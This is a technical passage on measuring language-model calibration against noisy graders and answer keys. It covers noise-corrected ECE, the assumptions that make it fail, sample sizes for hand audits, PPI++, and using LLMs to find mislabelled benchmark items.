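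Hanada and Futami then replace every mark $m$ with $(m-a)/(b-a)$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, an acceptance becomes 1.125 and a rejection becomes −0.125. Neither value can be a probability, but over many answers their average approaches the true accuracy. Noise-corrected ECE is ordinary ECE calculated with these averages, and it can give more weight to more reliable graders.

A majority vote of these three graders would still reject 2.8% of the true answers and accept 2.8% of the false ones, so it wouldn't remove the bias completely. With graders this good, the remaining bias is small, and in one of the paper's simulations majority voting did about as well as the correction. Like ordinary ECE, the corrected score tends to come out too high by chance. In a simulation with 8,000 examples, a perfectly calibrated predictor averaged a corrected ECE of about 0.013.

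Hanada and Futami tested the method on four tabular datasets. In one, ACSIncome, classifiers use American survey data to predict whether a person's income is above a threshold. The researchers treated the original labels as true and simulated two to four annotators by flipping labels at error rates between 2% and 30%. They then recalibrated the classifiers with fixed bins, dividing the confidence scale into ten parts and replacing each prediction with the average label in its part.

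Recalibrating to the raw votes raised the average ECE on ACSIncome from 0.066 to 0.092, while recalibrating to the corrected votes lowered it to 0.008. The fixed-bin method with corrected votes also improved calibration on the other three data sets. Fitting a temperature to corrected votes was less reliable, and it raised ECE from 0.107 to 0.121 on MEPS, a medical survey data set.

The researchers simulated the votes, so the annotators' mistakes were independent and unrelated to the classifiers' confidence, as the method assumes. Real annotators are a harder test. Hanada and Futami took the photographs mentioned earlier, each labelled by three people, and reduced the labels to "animal" or "vehicle". The table shows the ECE of one image classifier measured against three standards.

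| Version of the classifier | Original labels | Raw votes | Corrected votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Recalibrated to raw votes | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Recalibrated to corrected votes | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

The second version looks far better than the third when judged by the raw votes. The corrected votes put them in the right order and come close to the actual scores, without using the original labels. This is encouraging, but people probably share few misconceptions about which photographs show animals, and the method would have more difficulty with popular myths.

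### When the corrections fail

These corrections use the same error rates at every level of confidence. Suppose $b$ is 0.92 on average but 0.98 for a model's most confident answers, perhaps because those questions are easy and have reliable answer keys. If 90% of these answers are true, the grader accepts 88.4% of them, and the formula turns that into 96%. A calibrated model would look overconfident by less than two points before the correction and underconfident by six points after it.

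Estimating the rates from repeated marks also requires that the graders make mistakes independently. Take the earlier example with three graders, but suppose that 50 of the 200 false answers repeat a popular myth that all three believe, so they all accept those 50. The Dawid–Skene model, fitted to the new totals, estimates that 848 answers are true, when only 800 are. It also estimates that each grader accepts 10% of false answers, when the actual figure is about a third. A language model that gave each answer 85% confidence would look almost perfectly calibrated, but it would be overconfident by five points.

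The evaluator would get no warning, because the wrong estimates reproduce the totals exactly.

If the evaluator instead measures $a$ by checking answers against primary evidence, shared mistakes simply make $a$ larger. Hanada and Futami point out that the correction doesn't need independent annotators once the error rates are known. But a model is probably more confident when it repeats a myth than when it makes an ordinary mistake, so $a$ probably rises with confidence. The evaluator should therefore measure it separately for the most confident answers.

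A grader's error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The difference $b - a$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident result with the wrong sign, making the more accurate model appear less accurate. In a simulation with a weak grader, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one when the grader's error rates on the two models differed enough.

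The correction works only if $b$ is larger than $a$, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. For the Gemma answers, the 95% confidence interval for $b - a$ included zero, so the grader may have done no better than chance. Dividing by 0.09 also multiplies any error in the observed accuracy by 11. An evaluator should replace a grader this weak rather than correct its marks.

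### Checking answers by hand

Checking a sample by hand avoids most of these assumptions, but the sample has to include answers marked right as well as those marked wrong. An audit of only the answers marked wrong, like the one Meyer and colleagues did for TriviaQA, can raise measured accuracy but never lower it.

The number of checks depends on the precision the evaluator wants. To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

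$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

checks. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this is about 1,800. A margin of two points needs only about 460. Small benchmarks need fewer checks because the sample covers much of the test. For one with 2,500 questions, about 1,050 are enough for a one-point margin.

Even an exact error rate gives only the wide limits described earlier. For each false key, the auditor should also record whether the model's answer was correct, matched the false key, or was wrong in another way, since only the first two cases change the score.

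An evaluator who is interested in one model can save effort by checking accepted and rejected answers separately. For example, the grader accepted 830 of the 1,000 answers with 90% confidence. If the evaluator checks all 170 rejected answers and finds that 72 are true, measured accuracy rises to 90.2%. The evaluator then checks a random sample of 300 accepted answers. If none is false, at most about 1% of all accepted answers are false, with 95% confidence (a common rule of thumb divides three by the number of checks). True accuracy is then between about 89.4% and 90.2%, after only 470 checks.

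If 15 of the 300 are false, the estimate falls to about 86%. The model is then overconfident by four points, which an audit of the rejected answers alone would not have revealed.

When there are too many rejected answers to check, the evaluator can mark a random sample by hand and combine those marks with the automatic ones. Suppose the evaluator marks 200 randomly chosen answers and finds 88% true, while the automatic grader accepted 80% of the same 200 but 83% of the whole group. The sample was apparently a little harder than the rest, so the evaluator can add the three-point difference and estimate that 91% of the whole group is true. A method called PPI++ multiplies this adjustment by a factor chosen to reduce random error. It doesn't assume fixed error rates, but it needs hand marks for every model. In Fiedler's simulations, it remained fairly reliable as the grader got worse.

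All of these methods assume that the hand marks are correct. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two experts who rechecked disputed labels agreed on only 76% of them at first, and on 93% after discussion. Disputed labels are harder to judge than average, but if auditors are wrong on more than 1% of labels, a sample large enough for a one-point margin of error is of little use.

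### Using language models to find false labels

Nahum and colleagues also tested whether language models can identify the labels most likely to be wrong, for the experts to review. They took 160 examples from each of four data sets whose labels indicate whether a text is factually consistent with a source. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judged each example with four different prompts, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. Experts then reviewed the examples where the models' combined verdict differed from the label, without seeing the label or the verdict.

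The models disagreed with 18% to 39% of the labels, depending on the data set. The experts found that 6% to 21% of all the labels were wrong, so slightly under half of the disagreements were label errors. The proportion rose with the models' confidence, and when the models disagreed with more than 95% confidence, they were right more than two thirds of the time. An evaluator with a small budget can therefore find more errors per check by starting with the most confident disagreements.

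Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa, a smaller model the researchers had trained on the original kind of label, fell in accuracy from 76% to 73%. Its AUROC rank fell from second to eighth of nine. The researchers conclude that many of the language models' apparent mistakes were label errors.

That conclusion is probably right, but the size of the gain is less certain. The experts reviewed only labels that the models disagreed with, so every correction moved a label towards the models' combined verdict. GPT-4 supplied half of that verdict, so its score was almost guaranteed to improve somewhat. GPT-4o, which did not contribute to that verdict, rose from 74% to 83%, but it may share many of GPT-4's mistakes. The search also missed any false labels that the models agreed with.

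Replacing disputed labels without expert review would be much worse. Suppose a model disputes 100 labels with 97% confidence and is right about 67 of them. If an evaluator automatically replaces all 100 labels with the model's answers, its measured accuracy on these examples rises from 0% to 100%. The model then looks almost perfectly calibrated, although its true accuracy is 67%. The new key corrects 67 labels but also adopts the model's 33 errors.

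Automatic replacement is easier to defend for training data. When Nahum and colleagues flipped the labels that the models contradicted with the highest confidence, smaller models trained on the relabeled data improved by up to 4% on a test set with expert-reviewed labels. Some false labels are acceptable in a training set if most of the changes are improvements, and the researchers could measure the benefit on a separate test. An evaluator who replaces the test labels this way has no separate test left for measuring the benefit.

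Using a different model to find suspicious labels reduces the circularity, but only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the models under test. A better safeguard is to have experts check a random sample of the labels that no model disputed. If 4% of the sampled labels are false, and undisputed labels make up 70% of the test, then about 2.8% of all the test's labels are false ones that the search missed. The evaluator can use this estimate when calculating bounds on the true ECE, even without knowing which undisputed labels are false.
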